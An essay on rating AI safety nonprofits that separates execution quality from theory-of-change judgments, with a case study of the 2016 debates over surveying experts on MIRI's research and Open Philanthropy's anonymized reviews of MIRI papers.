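# Separating execution quality from theory-of-change judgments in ratings of AI safety organizations

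## What execution quality and theory of change mean in a rating

AI safety organizations work to lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Some do technical research, some write and promote policy, and others train people for either kind of work. Many are nonprofits that rely largely on donations, so someone has to decide which ones deserve the money.

Grantmakers at foundations and funds such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Long-Term Future Fund make many of those decisions. They read applications, question applicants and recommend grants. Advisers do similar work for individual donors. Researchers also rate each other's organizations less formally, and their opinions reach funders through references or word of mouth.

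If grantmakers could measure how much risk an organization had removed, they would have little need for opinions about it. Some fields of charity come fairly close to this. GiveWell, an evaluator best known for its work on global health, publishes estimates of what a donation buys. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) cites its estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation, then GiveWell's top charity, could prevent the loss of one year of life for about $100. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks for the same kind of number, for instance that giving $10 million to a particular group would cut the risk of extinction from AI by 2035 by between 0.01% and 0.1%.

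Michael Dickens, who builds cost-effectiveness models himself, replied to Trazzi that nobody could produce such a figure with anything near GiveWell's rigor. Someone could make a rough estimate, but they would have to invent numbers for the most uncertain inputs. Readers would disagree about those numbers, and changing them would radically change the result. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, added that the field changes too fast to rely on evidence that takes many years to produce. She said one study GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, while a line of AI research can go in and out of fashion in a few years. An organization that works with one political party may lose most of its expected value after an election.

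Some people have tried to quantify the benefit anyway. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures it in units of a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. One commenter there grew more skeptical of such estimates because they are hard to get right even in global health, where feedback is much clearer and tighter. The estimates are difficult because they concern a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If it never happens, it will be hard to know which organization deserves credit.

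So the people who rate these groups rely on judgment, and outsiders see little of it. Austin Chen of Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, said in Trazzi's thread that AI safety is a tight-knit field where impressions travel by word of mouth, and that large funders have little incentive to publish their analyses. *GiveWell for AI safety* (Nottingham, 2025) shows how far an outsider can get without those analyses. After about twenty hours, Nottingham had sorted organizations by aim, separating those that build checks on dangerous models from those that try to make the models themselves safer. She then listed thirteen nonprofits in the second group, found six that were publicly seeking donations, and was "pretty unsure" how to rank those six. She could tell from public material what each group was attempting, but not how well it was doing it.

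### Two judgments inside one score

Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, describes grantmakers as judging a proposal on two axes. Project value is whether the project is important and would serve the funder's goals. Applicant fit is whether the applicants are competent and will carry the project out well.

Execution quality is how well an organization does what it sets out to do, including the competence of its staff, the quality of its output and the soundness of its operations. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an organization's work should reduce risk. For example, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities might expect its tests to reveal a problem, the developer to delay the release in response, and the delay to leave time for a fix. A rater could think the tests are excellent but doubt each of the later steps.

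People who evaluate social programs have long used this distinction. *The Essence of Program Theory*, a chapter by Sue Funnell and Patricia Rogers, explains it with an imaginary program that gives each participant seven apples a week to improve their health. If the participants end up no healthier than a control group, the cause could be implementation failure ("not done right"), such as apples that never arrived or arrived unripe. It could also be theory failure ("done right but still did not work"), where people ate good apples every day and their health stayed the same. An evaluator who measures only the apples supplied and the participants' health can't tell which happened. The evaluator also has to check whether the apples arrived, whether people ate them, and whether their vitamin C levels rose.

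The two failures call for different remedies. In *Theory of Change*, Rogers (2014) describes a program that trains officials so that they will develop new policies. If the training sessions went badly, the program should run better ones. If they went well but no policy followed because the obstacle was opposition from influential organizations, not lack of skill, the program has to rethink its whole strategy.

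Raters of AI safety organizations have less evidence than the apple evaluator because they can't observe the final result at all. They can see whether an organization delivered its work and sometimes whether anyone used it. They have to judge the later links in the theory of change by argument, and their disagreements about AI affect those judgments.

### Three parts of execution quality

Execution quality is itself a bundle, and its parts differ in how easily a skeptic of the strategy can judge them.

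Output quality is how well finished work meets the standards of its own field. Reviewers can check whether a proof is valid, whether an experiment has the right controls, and whether a legal memo gets the statute right. A mathematician who thinks a theorem is irrelevant to AI risk can still check its proof. Of the three parts, this one looks the least affected by disagreement about strategy, although most fields also praise work as "important" or "interesting", which are much less neutral judgments than "correct".

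To rate progress toward an organization's own goals, a rater checks whether it delivered what it promised, such as a public test suite within a year and ten trained researchers within two. The rater doesn't have to believe in the goals, but the organization must have set meaningful ones. An organization can score well by promising little, and a rater who wants to correct for that must judge how ambitious the promises were.

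Execution quality also includes management and operations: whether the group hires well, keeps its people, controls its money, and tells funders the truth. These matter under almost any strategy. They are also the hardest for an outsider to see, which is why grantmakers ask for references. A commenter on Kim's post objected that referees have hardly any incentive to be honest.

The OECD's *Evaluation Criteria* (2019), a core reference for evaluators of development aid, makes a similar split. It places the theory of change under "relevance", which is whether a project is doing the right things. Whether the project achieves its objectives falls under "effectiveness", and how well staff implement it falls under "efficiency". Effectiveness corresponds to progress toward the organization's own goals, and efficiency overlaps with management and operations. The separation is incomplete, though,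 because the definition of effectiveness includes a note that evaluators should take account of the objectives' relative importance. Two evaluators who disagree about what matters could therefore score the same results differently.

(Relevance has a narrower sense when the subject is AI safety: how much a line of work would reduce risk if it succeeded.)

Funders' own criteria also mix theory-of-change judgments into assessments of execution. *Our grantmaking process*, a page from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, lists theory of change and track record as separate factors in the fund's decisions. Under track record, however, the fund says it favors candidates with previous "valuable work". A rater who thinks an applicant's old research agenda was a dead end will find little valuable work in it, however good the papers were.

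### Where the choice of strategy belongs

An organization's choice of strategy is hard to assign to just one of the two judgments. It belongs to the theory of change by definition, but a bad choice may also be evidence of poor competence in the people who made it.

A group might run a disciplined campaign, with punctual events and accurate briefings, for a treaty that a particular rater thinks no government will ever sign. The rater may still doubt the judgment of people who spend three years on it, and may trust them less with other work. Rogers's training program raises the same doubt. The theory was wrong even though the sessions were fine, and a sharper team might have noticed the opposition before scheduling them.

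Kim offers a partial solution by dividing the work behind a grant into three jobs: diagnosing what the field needs, designing a project to meet that need, and carrying the project out. A person can be good at the first without being good at the last, and presumably vice versa. The division works well for an outside contractor with a fixed brief. It works less well for an independent institute, which does all three jobs itself. A donor who funds such an institute for five years is paying for its judgment in choosing new projects as well as its work on them.

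The most workable approach is probably to treat whether the strategy is right as a question about theory of change, and how the organization chose it as a question about execution. Execution then includes whether the staff looked for objections, set milestones and changed course after missing them, all of which a rater can examine without first settling who is right about AI. The two are harder to separate in practice, because a rater who finds the conclusion absurd will tend to find the reasoning poor as well.

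Psychologists call it the halo effect when a rater's general impression pulls scores on separate qualities together, as when a teacher who likes a pupil also gives the pupil's handwriting a higher mark. A rater who thinks less of a team because it chose a bad strategy may be making this error or drawing a fair inference, and both produce the same pattern in the scores.

### A simple model

Suppose that an organization's plan rests on one premise about the world, for example that governments will act on warnings from safety tests. A rater's overall rating, meaning one score for the organization's expected value with execution and theory of change combined, then comes to:

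overall rating = probability that the premise holds × value if it holds × execution

The theory-of-change judgment combines the first two factors, the second of which is relevance. Execution is the share of the available value that this particular team would capture, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In an invented example, a plan is worth 10 if its premise is true and 0 if it is false. Raters A and B agree that the team is good but disagree about the premise. Raters C and D are equally unsure of the premise and disagree about the team.

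| Rater | Probability of premise | Value if true | Execution | Overall rating | Rating if the premise is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 8 |
| B | 10% | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 |
| C | 40% | 10 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 9 |
| D | 40% | 10 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3 |

Someone who sees only the overall ratings sees two pairs of people who disagree, and A and B seem further apart than C and D. The reader can't tell that A and B have the same opinion of the staff, because a single score doesn't determine both how likely a rater thinks the premise is and how good they think the team is. B's score would also be 0.8 if B were 80% sure of the premise and thought the team nearly useless, at 0.1.

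This ambiguity affects the rated organization most, because B's score could mean that it needs a new plan or that it needs new people. Nottingham quotes the director of CAIP, which Open Philanthropy had declined to fund, as not knowing "what criteria or measurement system they're using". An applicant that receives only a low overall score or a rejection without reasons knows about as little.

The last column removes the ambiguity by showing each rater's conditional rating, which is the rating they would give if a stated worldview or theory of change were correct, whether or not they believe it is. A and B both give 8, so they disagree about the premise, while C gives 9 and D gives 3, so they disagree about the team. Dividing a rater's overall rating by their conditional rating also gives the probability they assign to the premise (for B, 0.8 ÷ 8 = 10%).

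Many real plans would do some good even if their main premise failed, and a few might do harm, which a model with a floor at zero can't represent. The formula also treats the three factors as independent, but they may not be when raters judge the choice of strategy. If B marks the team down for believing something B finds implausible, B's score for the third factor partly reflects the first.

### What a conditional rating asks of a rater

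In Trazzi's thread, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, agreed that a general ranking was "doomed" because of the "enormous fundamental cruxes" involved. A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's verdict. He thought it might work to group the possible worldviews and estimate what an extra million dollars would do according to each.

*Double Crux* is an essay on a technique for working through disagreements from the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches reasoning skills. Two people who disagree about a conclusion A look for an underlying belief B that determines what each of them thinks about A. They may still disagree about B, but they now agree that A follows if B is true and doesn't if B is false, which settles a good part of the dispute. A conditional rating has the same "if B, then A" form, with a score in place of A.

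If the method works, people who believe in a plan can use a skeptic's rating of it. B would never fund this plan, but a donor who gives its premise a 70% chance of being true can multiply B's conditional rating of 8 by 0.7 to get 5.6. Organizations could then draw on evaluators who don't share their outlook.

Worldviews are too imprecise to serve as the supposition, though. Karnofsky used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favor one kind of giving over another, such as farm animal welfare over global health. He noted that such a set mixes uncertainty about facts, morality and method, which can be very difficult to disentangle. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* similarly describes assumptions about what matters morally and how change happens. Within AI safety, the word usually covers a smaller set of beliefs about AI and the world, such as how soon very capable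 systems will arrive or how hard it will be to make them do what people intend. These beliefs determine which theories of change look promising.

Two raters who both suppose that such systems will arrive within five years can still disagree about whether a given research program would help, which in the model is a disagreement about value if the premise holds. Their conditional ratings will then differ even if they think equally well of the staff. To isolate execution, raters also have to take the theory of change as given, by supposing that the program, done well, would reduce risk by a specified amount, and then rate how well the staff carry it out.

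Raters may fail to assume a premise even when it is stated precisely. Suppose B thinks the premise foolish and, when asked to assume it, answers 5 where A answers 8. B may have noticed real weaknesses in the team. Or B's low opinion of the strategy may have lowered the score, in which case a donor who uses it will value the plan at 3.5 when the better figure was 5.6. Telling these explanations apart takes many ratings and some statistics, usually starting with inter-rater agreement, the degree to which different raters give the same item similar scores, beyond what chance would produce. If conditional ratings work as intended, people with opposed views of a strategy should agree about execution much more closely than they agree overall. Whether they do depends on how well raters can assume something they don't believe.

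## The 2016 dispute over surveying experts about MIRI's work

In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that did mathematical research on AI systems smarter than people. It had spent about $948,000 in 2014 and was planning for roughly $1.8 million a year. Nate Soares had been its executive director since June 2015, according to *I am Nate Soares, AMA*.

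Soares and Fallenstein had set out MIRI's research program in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Its questions included how a machine should model a world that contains the machine itself, and how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't proved. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described the purpose as clearing up confusion about ideas like "alignment" so that later developers could see the problem properly. MIRI didn't expect the answers to provide a design for safe AI. Soares cited his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison to people trying to land on the Moon before anyone has worked out Newtonian mechanics. Donors who found the comparison apt might value a theorem about idealized reasoners very highly, while others might see mathematics with no obvious bearing on AI risk, and few in either group could check the theorem.

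### Wiblin's proposal

Robert Wiblin (2016), a writer in the effective altruism movement, posted *Let's conduct a survey on the quality of MIRI's implementation* on 19 February. He thought he could assess the case for working on AI risk and the general competence and trustworthiness of MIRI's staff, and he was satisfied with both. He felt unable to assess the quality of MIRI's past research or whether its priorities were sensible, so giving to MIRI was partly "an act of faith" for people like him. He lacked the technical knowledge to judge either the research quality, which is part of execution, or the priorities, which are part of the theory of change.

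Wiblin suggested a confidential survey of 10 to 20 people, including present and past MIRI staff, people at related organizations, and mathematicians and computer scientists with little connection to MIRI. Separate questions would cover the quality of past output, the suitability of staff for their roles, the current strategy, and operations. Respondents would also say how useful more funding or staff would be, how MIRI compared with similar groups, and what it should change. Two or three people, ideally with different perspectives, would then summarize the answers without identifying anyone. He estimated that the survey would take 100 to 300 hours in total, which he put at under 1% of MIRI's annual budget. He said he would find a well-run survey convincing in either direction. None of the people who replied offered to run it.

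Wiblin wanted the survey's organizer to have a reputation for keeping confidences and to have never worked for MIRI. He also wanted someone who thought AI risk was an important cause but had no particular convictions about which approach or organization was best, since those questions divide people within AI safety.

He put no such condition on the respondents and didn't ask them to suppose anything. A respondent asked about past output could judge it as a mathematician checking proofs or as a donor hoping the papers would reduce risk. Separate questions would have shown whether critics of the strategy also rated the output poorly, but not why. Rater B's score of 5 in the earlier example has the same problem.

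### Why Soares thought progress and goals go together

MIRI replied the next day in a comment that *All of So8res's Comments + Replies* lists under Soares's username. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was already evaluating the technical agenda and that MIRI planned a separate, independent evaluation of its "organizational efficacy" later in the year. He doubted that Wiblin's survey would reveal much about the research. MIRI deliberately chose problems that academia and industry had little incentive to work on, he argued, so its papers would fit awkwardly into existing fields however well the team did its job.

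Soares thought evaluators should investigate whether MIRI had chosen good research targets and whether it was making good progress toward them. This looks like the split between theory of change and execution. But he then argued that it was hard to explain MIRI's progress to a judge without also explaining its targets. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. MIRI hadn't yet hit any of its key targets, so evaluators had no finished solution to check.
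2. They would have to look at smaller results, which count as progress only if they lead toward a target.
3. Whether a result leads there depends on the shortcuts it takes. A theorem can be correct and still bring nobody closer, because it assumes away the hard part.
4. Which shortcuts are acceptable depends on why the target matters.
5. So explaining the progress usually requires explaining the case for the target too.

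MIRI's own work supplies an example. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, said in the institute's October 2016 question-and-answer session that the group asked how one would build a system in principle, for instance with unlimited computing resources. This was a reasonable simplification for people who wanted to understand the problem before solving it efficiently, though an engineer might call it cheating. MIRI couldn't also assume that the reasoner was bigger than the world it reasoned about, because it wanted to understand reasoners smaller than their environment. A reviewer who didn't know this purpose could reject the first assumption and accept the second, and would then mark down a useful result and praise a useless one.

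This is probably the best argument against separating the two judgments, and it rules out asking a stranger to rate MIRI's progress from the papers alone. But it only implies that evaluators need MIRI's reasons explained to them, and they can understand those reasons without accepting them. Once Soares has told a skeptic that a solution may assume unlimited computing power but not an oversized reasoner, the skeptic can apply both rules while still thinking the agenda is useless, which is all a conditional rating requires. Soares also promised to make the standards for a satisfactory solution more explicit. The more of them he wrote down, the less of the background case an evaluator would need to hear.

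Unwritten standards are a bigger problem. Soares said in 2018 that MIRI used to require an extremely close fit on "research taste" from its hires. He also said that, for the time being, people had to judge the value of its newer work mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations. If talented and sympathetic mathematicians needed the right taste to contribute, a skeptic with a list of rules probably couldn't judge every intermediate result reliably. When the rules didn't cover a result, the skeptic would have to guess whether MIRI would count it as progress, and could easily fall back on a general opinion of the agenda.

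### Which parts of execution the argument affects

The argument has little bearing on management and operations. Soares seems to have agreed, since he planned an independent evaluation of MIRI's organizational efficacy and raised no similar worry about it. One commenter proposed that MIRI and its peer organizations review each other's efficacy regularly.

It also doesn't apply to whether a proof is correct, though it does apply to whether a result is interesting. In the October session someone asked for predictions about the reception of MIRI's new paper on logical induction, a model of how a reasoner with limited computing power can form sensible beliefs about mathematical facts. MIRI's side answered for machine-learning researchers who already found value in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. They gave a 70% chance that, after a couple of hours with the paper, at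 least 40% of these researchers would rate it at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. Researchers who saw no relevance in that kind of theory probably wouldn't find the paper compelling either. So MIRI's side expected some outsiders to see merit in the work fairly quickly, but mainly those already interested in such theory.

Several commenters on Wiblin's post hoped to avoid such judgments by using measures such as publication and citation counts. One suggested comparing MIRI's publications per dollar with those of academic groups and guessed that MIRI would look bad, but warned that the comparison might be unfair to a group in an unusual branch of science. Another pointed to several dozen conference papers, many of which had about five citations, mostly from MIRI itself and associated groups. Soares's complaint about awkward fit applies to these measures, because a low count could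 mean either that the papers were weak or that researchers in existing fields weren't interested in them.

Judging staff can involve both execution quality and theory of change. An evaluator can judge a finance manager without any view on mathematical logic, but would find it hard to say whether MIRI had hired the right mathematicians without relying on MIRI's idea of research taste.

The argument applies in full to the remaining question, MIRI's progress toward its own goals, at least until the organization reaches a target or persistently misses it. Soares himself said that progress would then become much easier to evaluate. By October, his colleague Rob Bensinger was already offering outsiders some evidence about it. Asked how a person with college-level mathematics should evaluate MIRI, he separated whether it was working on the right problems from whether it was making reasonable progress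 "given that they're the right problems". He was willing to use the opinions of people outside MIRI to answer this second, conditional question. He cited a paper at a leading AI conference and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's opinion that "Logical Induction" was important and theoretically interesting. He also listed points against MIRI, including the lack of any significant public endorsement of its decision theory from leading decision theorists.

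### Who would answer the survey, and who would run it

Another commenter worried that the people who knew enough about MIRI to comment would tend to be those who liked the idea behind it. Most computer science professors had probably never heard of MIRI, and those who thought its concerns absurd wouldn't be following its work. Someone else thought the survey would be largely redundant, since the handful of qualified AI risk researchers already collaborated with MIRI and cited its papers.

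Sympathy with the idea is mainly a view about the theory of change, so if raters could keep the two judgments fully separate, a sympathetic panel would overrate MIRI's strategy but still score its execution fairly. Selection biases the execution scores only if respondents let their general approval affect them, or if they are protecting friends and former colleagues. Selection does make the survey useless as a test of separation, because agreement among people who share a worldview doesn't show whether their opponents would agree with them.

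The commenter who raised the problem suggested asking mathematicians who had remarked on one of MIRI's papers, asking people who had attended its workshops but not gone on to work there, or paying someone independent to get to know the work. Paying someone seems the most promising option, given Soares's argument. If a fair rating takes many hours of explanation, unpaid raters will mostly be people who already think the subject is worth that time. Others in the thread wanted MIRI to have no part in choosing respondents, and wanted the report to show separately the views of MIRI's employees and of people MIRI had suggested.

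The requirement that Wiblin's organizer think AI risk important drew a similar objection. One participant said it seemed to favor MIRI from the start, and preferred someone who had heard the arguments and had no strong opinion. Someone replied that believers have a powerful motive to get the answer right because they "don't want to die," whereas a person who thought the cause foolish might be tempted to make MIRI look bad. This side of the argument held that a neutral person would probably be fine, but that few such people existed and they might not care enough to do the work. The thread didn't settle this. Splitting the job between a believer and a skeptic might have been easier than finding one neutral person, and Wiblin already wanted people with different perspectives to compile the results.

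Another reply went further and claimed that the survey is moot for anyone who thinks the probability of extinction from AI is negligible, because MIRI must then be ineffective. That is true of an overall rating but not of a rating of execution. Such a person could still check MIRI's proofs or accounts, and a favorable finding would be more useful to other donors because it came from someone with no stake in the cause.

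### The test Soares set, and what came of it

Gram_Stone, another commenter, wanted everyone to agree in advance on what results would count as good or bad performance, because otherwise people on both sides would read the same survey as support for what they already believed. Wiblin's post did not specify a threshold.

Soares's reply did contain one for the research, though he didn't present it as an answer to Gram_Stone. In 2015 he had named "naturalized AIXI" as an ambitious five-year target, meaning roughly a version of that ideal agent that works from inside the world it reasons about. If MIRI couldn't make concrete progress on it over the next four years, he would lose confidence in the approach and eventually change course dramatically. Concrete progress meant a satisfactory algorithm, with efficiency set aside, for any of five tasks:

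- reasoning under uncertainty about logical and mathematical facts;
- identifying the best available decision for a given set of preferences;
- learning about an environment from inside it;
- working out what a goal refers to in a realistic model of the world;
- reasoning about the behavior of smarter reasoners.

Soares added that success would also be some evidence that MIRI had chosen good targets, because informed critics often predicted that it couldn't achieve some of these results. That argument would work against critics who thought the problems were insoluble, but not against those who thought them soluble but irrelevant to AI risk, since they hadn't predicted failure.

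Soares reported a pass on his test within eight months. In MIRI's October 2016 session, he said that his colleague Scott Garrabrant's logical induction was serious progress on two, maybe three, of the five problems, and that it had raised his confidence in MIRI's methods. He also said it was only one step and not a tool for aligning AI systems. Soares had set the test, defined "satisfactory" and graded the result, so skeptics had limited reason to accept the grade. But he had named the problems publicly beforehand, and outside mathematicians could read the paper, which is more than most organizations offer.

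In 2017 MIRI started new lines of research that relied more on software, and it kept most of the results private by default, so outsiders couldn't check even whether that work was correct. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's implementation, the difficulty of the subject, or flaws in the underlying theory. The first and third are close to the apple evaluator's implementation failure and theory failure. Soares had helped to lead the work, believed in its aims and had access to all of it, but he still couldn't tell which explanation was right. Disagreement about worldviews therefore can't be the only reason that raters struggle to tell implementation failure from theory failure.

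Soares also said the work was moving too slowly, given how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive and how hard alignment looked. Someone who expected it in fifty years might have called the same pace satisfactory. The progress rating therefore depended on a worldview for a reason unrelated to shortcuts, although raters could address this by agreeing to assume the same deadline.

The 2020 verdict didn't cover the agent foundations research, which continued at MIRI for several more years. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy change were now its top priority, because MIRI had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team were to leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024). Donors kept asking how to judge the organization. In the discussion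 of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked for the costs, work hours and downstream effects of individual projects, and an employee answered that MIRI published some lists of its output but no exhaustive one.

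## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) conducted the evaluation that Soares mentioned in his reply to Wiblin. Its staff were considering a large grant to MIRI and had found its work especially hard to assess. They asked separately how relevant the research was to reducing AI risk and how much progress MIRI had made on it, and they didn't ask everyone both questions. They later published nine of the seventeen written reviews, so outsiders can see how well the reviewers kept the questions apart.

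### Who judged what

MIRI sent the funder five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. All five came from the agent foundations agenda:

- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (the reflection paper), by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on proof-checking software that can reason about its own proofs;
- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on a Bayesian way to define approximation algorithms;
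- "Inductive Coherence", on giving probabilities to mathematical statements while respecting the logical relations between them;
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" (the delays paper), on learning to predict the results of computations when those results may arrive very late;
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

The selection leaned toward work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute, and to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, because he was one of the reviewers.

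Christiano and three other AI researchers, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, served as technical advisors, and two of the four reviewed each of the first four papers. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Two of these academics reviewed each paper except the reflection paper, which had one academic reviewer because so few people had the right background. The funder didn't explain why this comes to seven reviews from eight academics. No academic reviewed logical induction because MIRI had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, reviewed it after MIRI presented it to them.

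Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, particularly its relevance to safer AI. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, talked to MIRI about management, staffing and budget. Beckstead, Dewey, executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisors then met for a day to discuss the research's quality and relevance together.

The advisors judged both relevance and progress, while the academics helped judge only progress. This division was sensible because the academics' opinions of AI risk did not formally count toward the result. The separation was less strict for the advisors, who gave both judgments on the same form and then discussed them at the same meeting.

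### How the funder worded its questions

Beckstead explained the plan to MIRI in an email, which Soares (2016) printed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. The academics would assess whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and how significant they were. Beckstead specified that he meant significance for something like improving the understanding of "reasoning under deductive limitations", not for reducing AI risk. Such reasoning is done by someone who can't work out every consequence of what they already know.

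The advisors would give two ratings. The first was how much progress the results made on MIRI's agenda, "holding aside what they think of the merit of MIRI's research agenda". The second was how much additional results of this kind would help with AI risk, taking the agenda's merit into account. The first is a conditional rating, and Beckstead asked for it a few months after Soares had argued that people can't easily judge MIRI's progress apart from its goals.

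Both forms appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Open Philanthropy told the academics that the authors believed their results shed light on standards for good reasoning under deductive limitations, then asked, "How significant do you feel these results are for that?" An academic could answer this without an opinion on whether such standards matter for AI safety. Open Philanthropy also asked how long a graduate student or a specialist would need to derive similar results.

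The advisors filled in a form that divided the argument into steps. They named the obstacle to safe AI that MIRI hoped to overcome and said whether they considered it real and important. Then, "assuming the obstacle is real", they said how far the results addressed it and whether another approach would do better. Finally, they compared the work's promise with that of other safety research, weighing "both probability of relevance and importance if relevant". This is close to the formula in the first section.

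The review form put less emphasis on execution than on significance. Open Philanthropy marked the questions about significance "most important" and made comments on novelty, technical quality and difficulty optional. In two of the four published advisor reviews, both of the reflection paper, the reviewer used the optional comments to say they weren't well qualified to judge the technical side.

### What the reviewers concluded

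On relevance, Open Philanthropy reported that its advisors generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. Some thought that solutions could help but would be hard to reach. The advisors agreed most firmly when assuming a specific future, with a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced AI powerful enough to transform society within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might support. It called this conclusion "particularly tentative", partly because some advisors saw significant value in versions of the approach if pursued effectively.

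Both the advisors and the academics judged the work's progress "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy also asked its advisors how much the five items amounted to in total, and summarized their answer as roughly what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" over one to three years. The advisors thought that a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

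The reflection paper was the main exception. Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe, and the new version must be able to do the same. Under Gödel's theorems, a strong logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply treat its own proofs as reliable. Fallenstein and Kumar built software that supports as many layers of such checking as the user wants, but each layer requires a stronger mathematical assumption. The academic reviewer called the results an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. The reviewer also warned that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

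"Optimal Predictors" received "very mixed reviews". Open Philanthropy published only the reviews of finished papers, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers of this draft disagreed about the mathematics, the writing or the importance of the problem.

The two academics who reviewed the delays paper disagreed about ordinary matters of craft. One thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in a month or two, while the other thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two. One listed several earlier papers on delayed feedback and said the delays paper had missed or misdescribed some of them, but the other considered the setup too new to have drawn on earlier work. Both thought the proofs weren't rigorous enough, and Soares accepted that the main proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

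These two people gave different answers about novelty and difficulty even though they weren't arguing about AI strategy. It would be unfair to expect raters with opposed worldviews to agree more closely than these two did, or to blame worldviews for all their remaining disagreement.

### Whether the two judgments came apart

The advisors' answers on the three finished papers allow a small test:

| Paper | Is the obstacle real or important? | If it is, do the results address it? | Overall promise |
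|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, first review | Skeptical, but with room for disagreement | A meaningful step forward | Fairly typical |
| Reflection, second review | Probably not | They advance a natural approach | Less promising than usual |
| Inductive Coherence | Possible, but not a very likely source of danger | Not much | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
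| Delays | Not especially, though better theory probably improves safety | Hardly at all | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

A single general impression did not determine all the answers. Both advisors who reviewed the reflection paper doubted that its problem would arise in real AI systems, yet they rated its results more highly than advisors rated those of the other papers. The reviewer of the delays paper was more sympathetic to the topic and thought it worthwhile for someone to explore MIRI's general approach, but found little technical contribution in the paper.

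So at least some advisors could reject a premise and still credit work based on it. The evidence is thin, though. Only three of the four advisors let the funder publish their anonymized reviews, so at least one of them wrote two of the four published reviews. The panel also had no committed supporter of the agenda whose scores could be compared with a skeptic's. Soares comes closest, and he agreed with the academics that the delays paper was not a large addition to knowledge and was pretty easy to come up with.

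Some advisors also had trouble with the supposition itself, because they had to identify MIRI's obstacle before they could assume it was real. The reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" found no explanation of it in the paper and little in MIRI's blog post. The reviewer of the delays paper wasn't sure what obstacle MIRI had in mind, offered some guesses, and added another after talking to other reviewers. When the first reviewer of the reflection paper tried to summarize MIRI's reasoning, Soares replied that the summary didn't quite capture it. If MIRI had written the premise and the funder had included it on the form, the advisors would at least have been assuming the same thing.

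Even a correct statement of the obstacle might not have given reviewers enough to assume. The reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" objected that its guarantees describe what a system will do given enough time to think, while safety depends on how a system behaves with limited time. Someone who fully accepts that faulty reasoning in AI is dangerous can still make this objection, because it concerns MIRI's choice to start with idealized systems. That choice is part of MIRI's theory of change, and nobody had asked the reviewer to assume it was right.

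The academics raised similar objections. All four who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" or the delays paper complained that the algorithms were slow or impractical. One reviewer assessed "Inductive Coherence" against two goals that he or she had chosen: modeling how real decision makers estimate probabilities and helping them do it better. Soares answered that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. Earlier theories of ideal reasoning couldn't run on any computer, so he counted an extremely slow algorithm as progress.

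His answer addresses only some of the complaints. One reviewer of the delays paper said it seemed "self-defeating" for MIRI to study how to reason with too little computing power by using a method that needs unlimited computing power. A supporter of MIRI's agenda could make the same criticism, since it judges the work on MIRI's own terms.

### The advisor who had thought longest about the subject

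Open Philanthropy noted that Christiano had thought about relevant topics for longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. It suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply and have a better sense of how the work could help. If so, the other advisors' low ratings may partly reflect how little time they had spent on the subject.

Long experience and optimism may also go together because people who think a subject is promising tend to stay with it, even if their optimism is mistaken. Christiano's earlier collaboration with MIRI may also have influenced his view. Dewey had worked with MIRI before too, but 100 hours of study left him unconvinced.

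Open Philanthropy didn't say whether Christiano was more optimistic about the agenda's relevance, about MIRI's progress, or both. If he rated only the relevance more highly, that would be consistent with judging the two separately. Rating both more highly could reflect either a halo effect or a better understanding of the work. The published reviews are anonymous, so we can't use them to find out.

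### MIRI's predictions and what they imply

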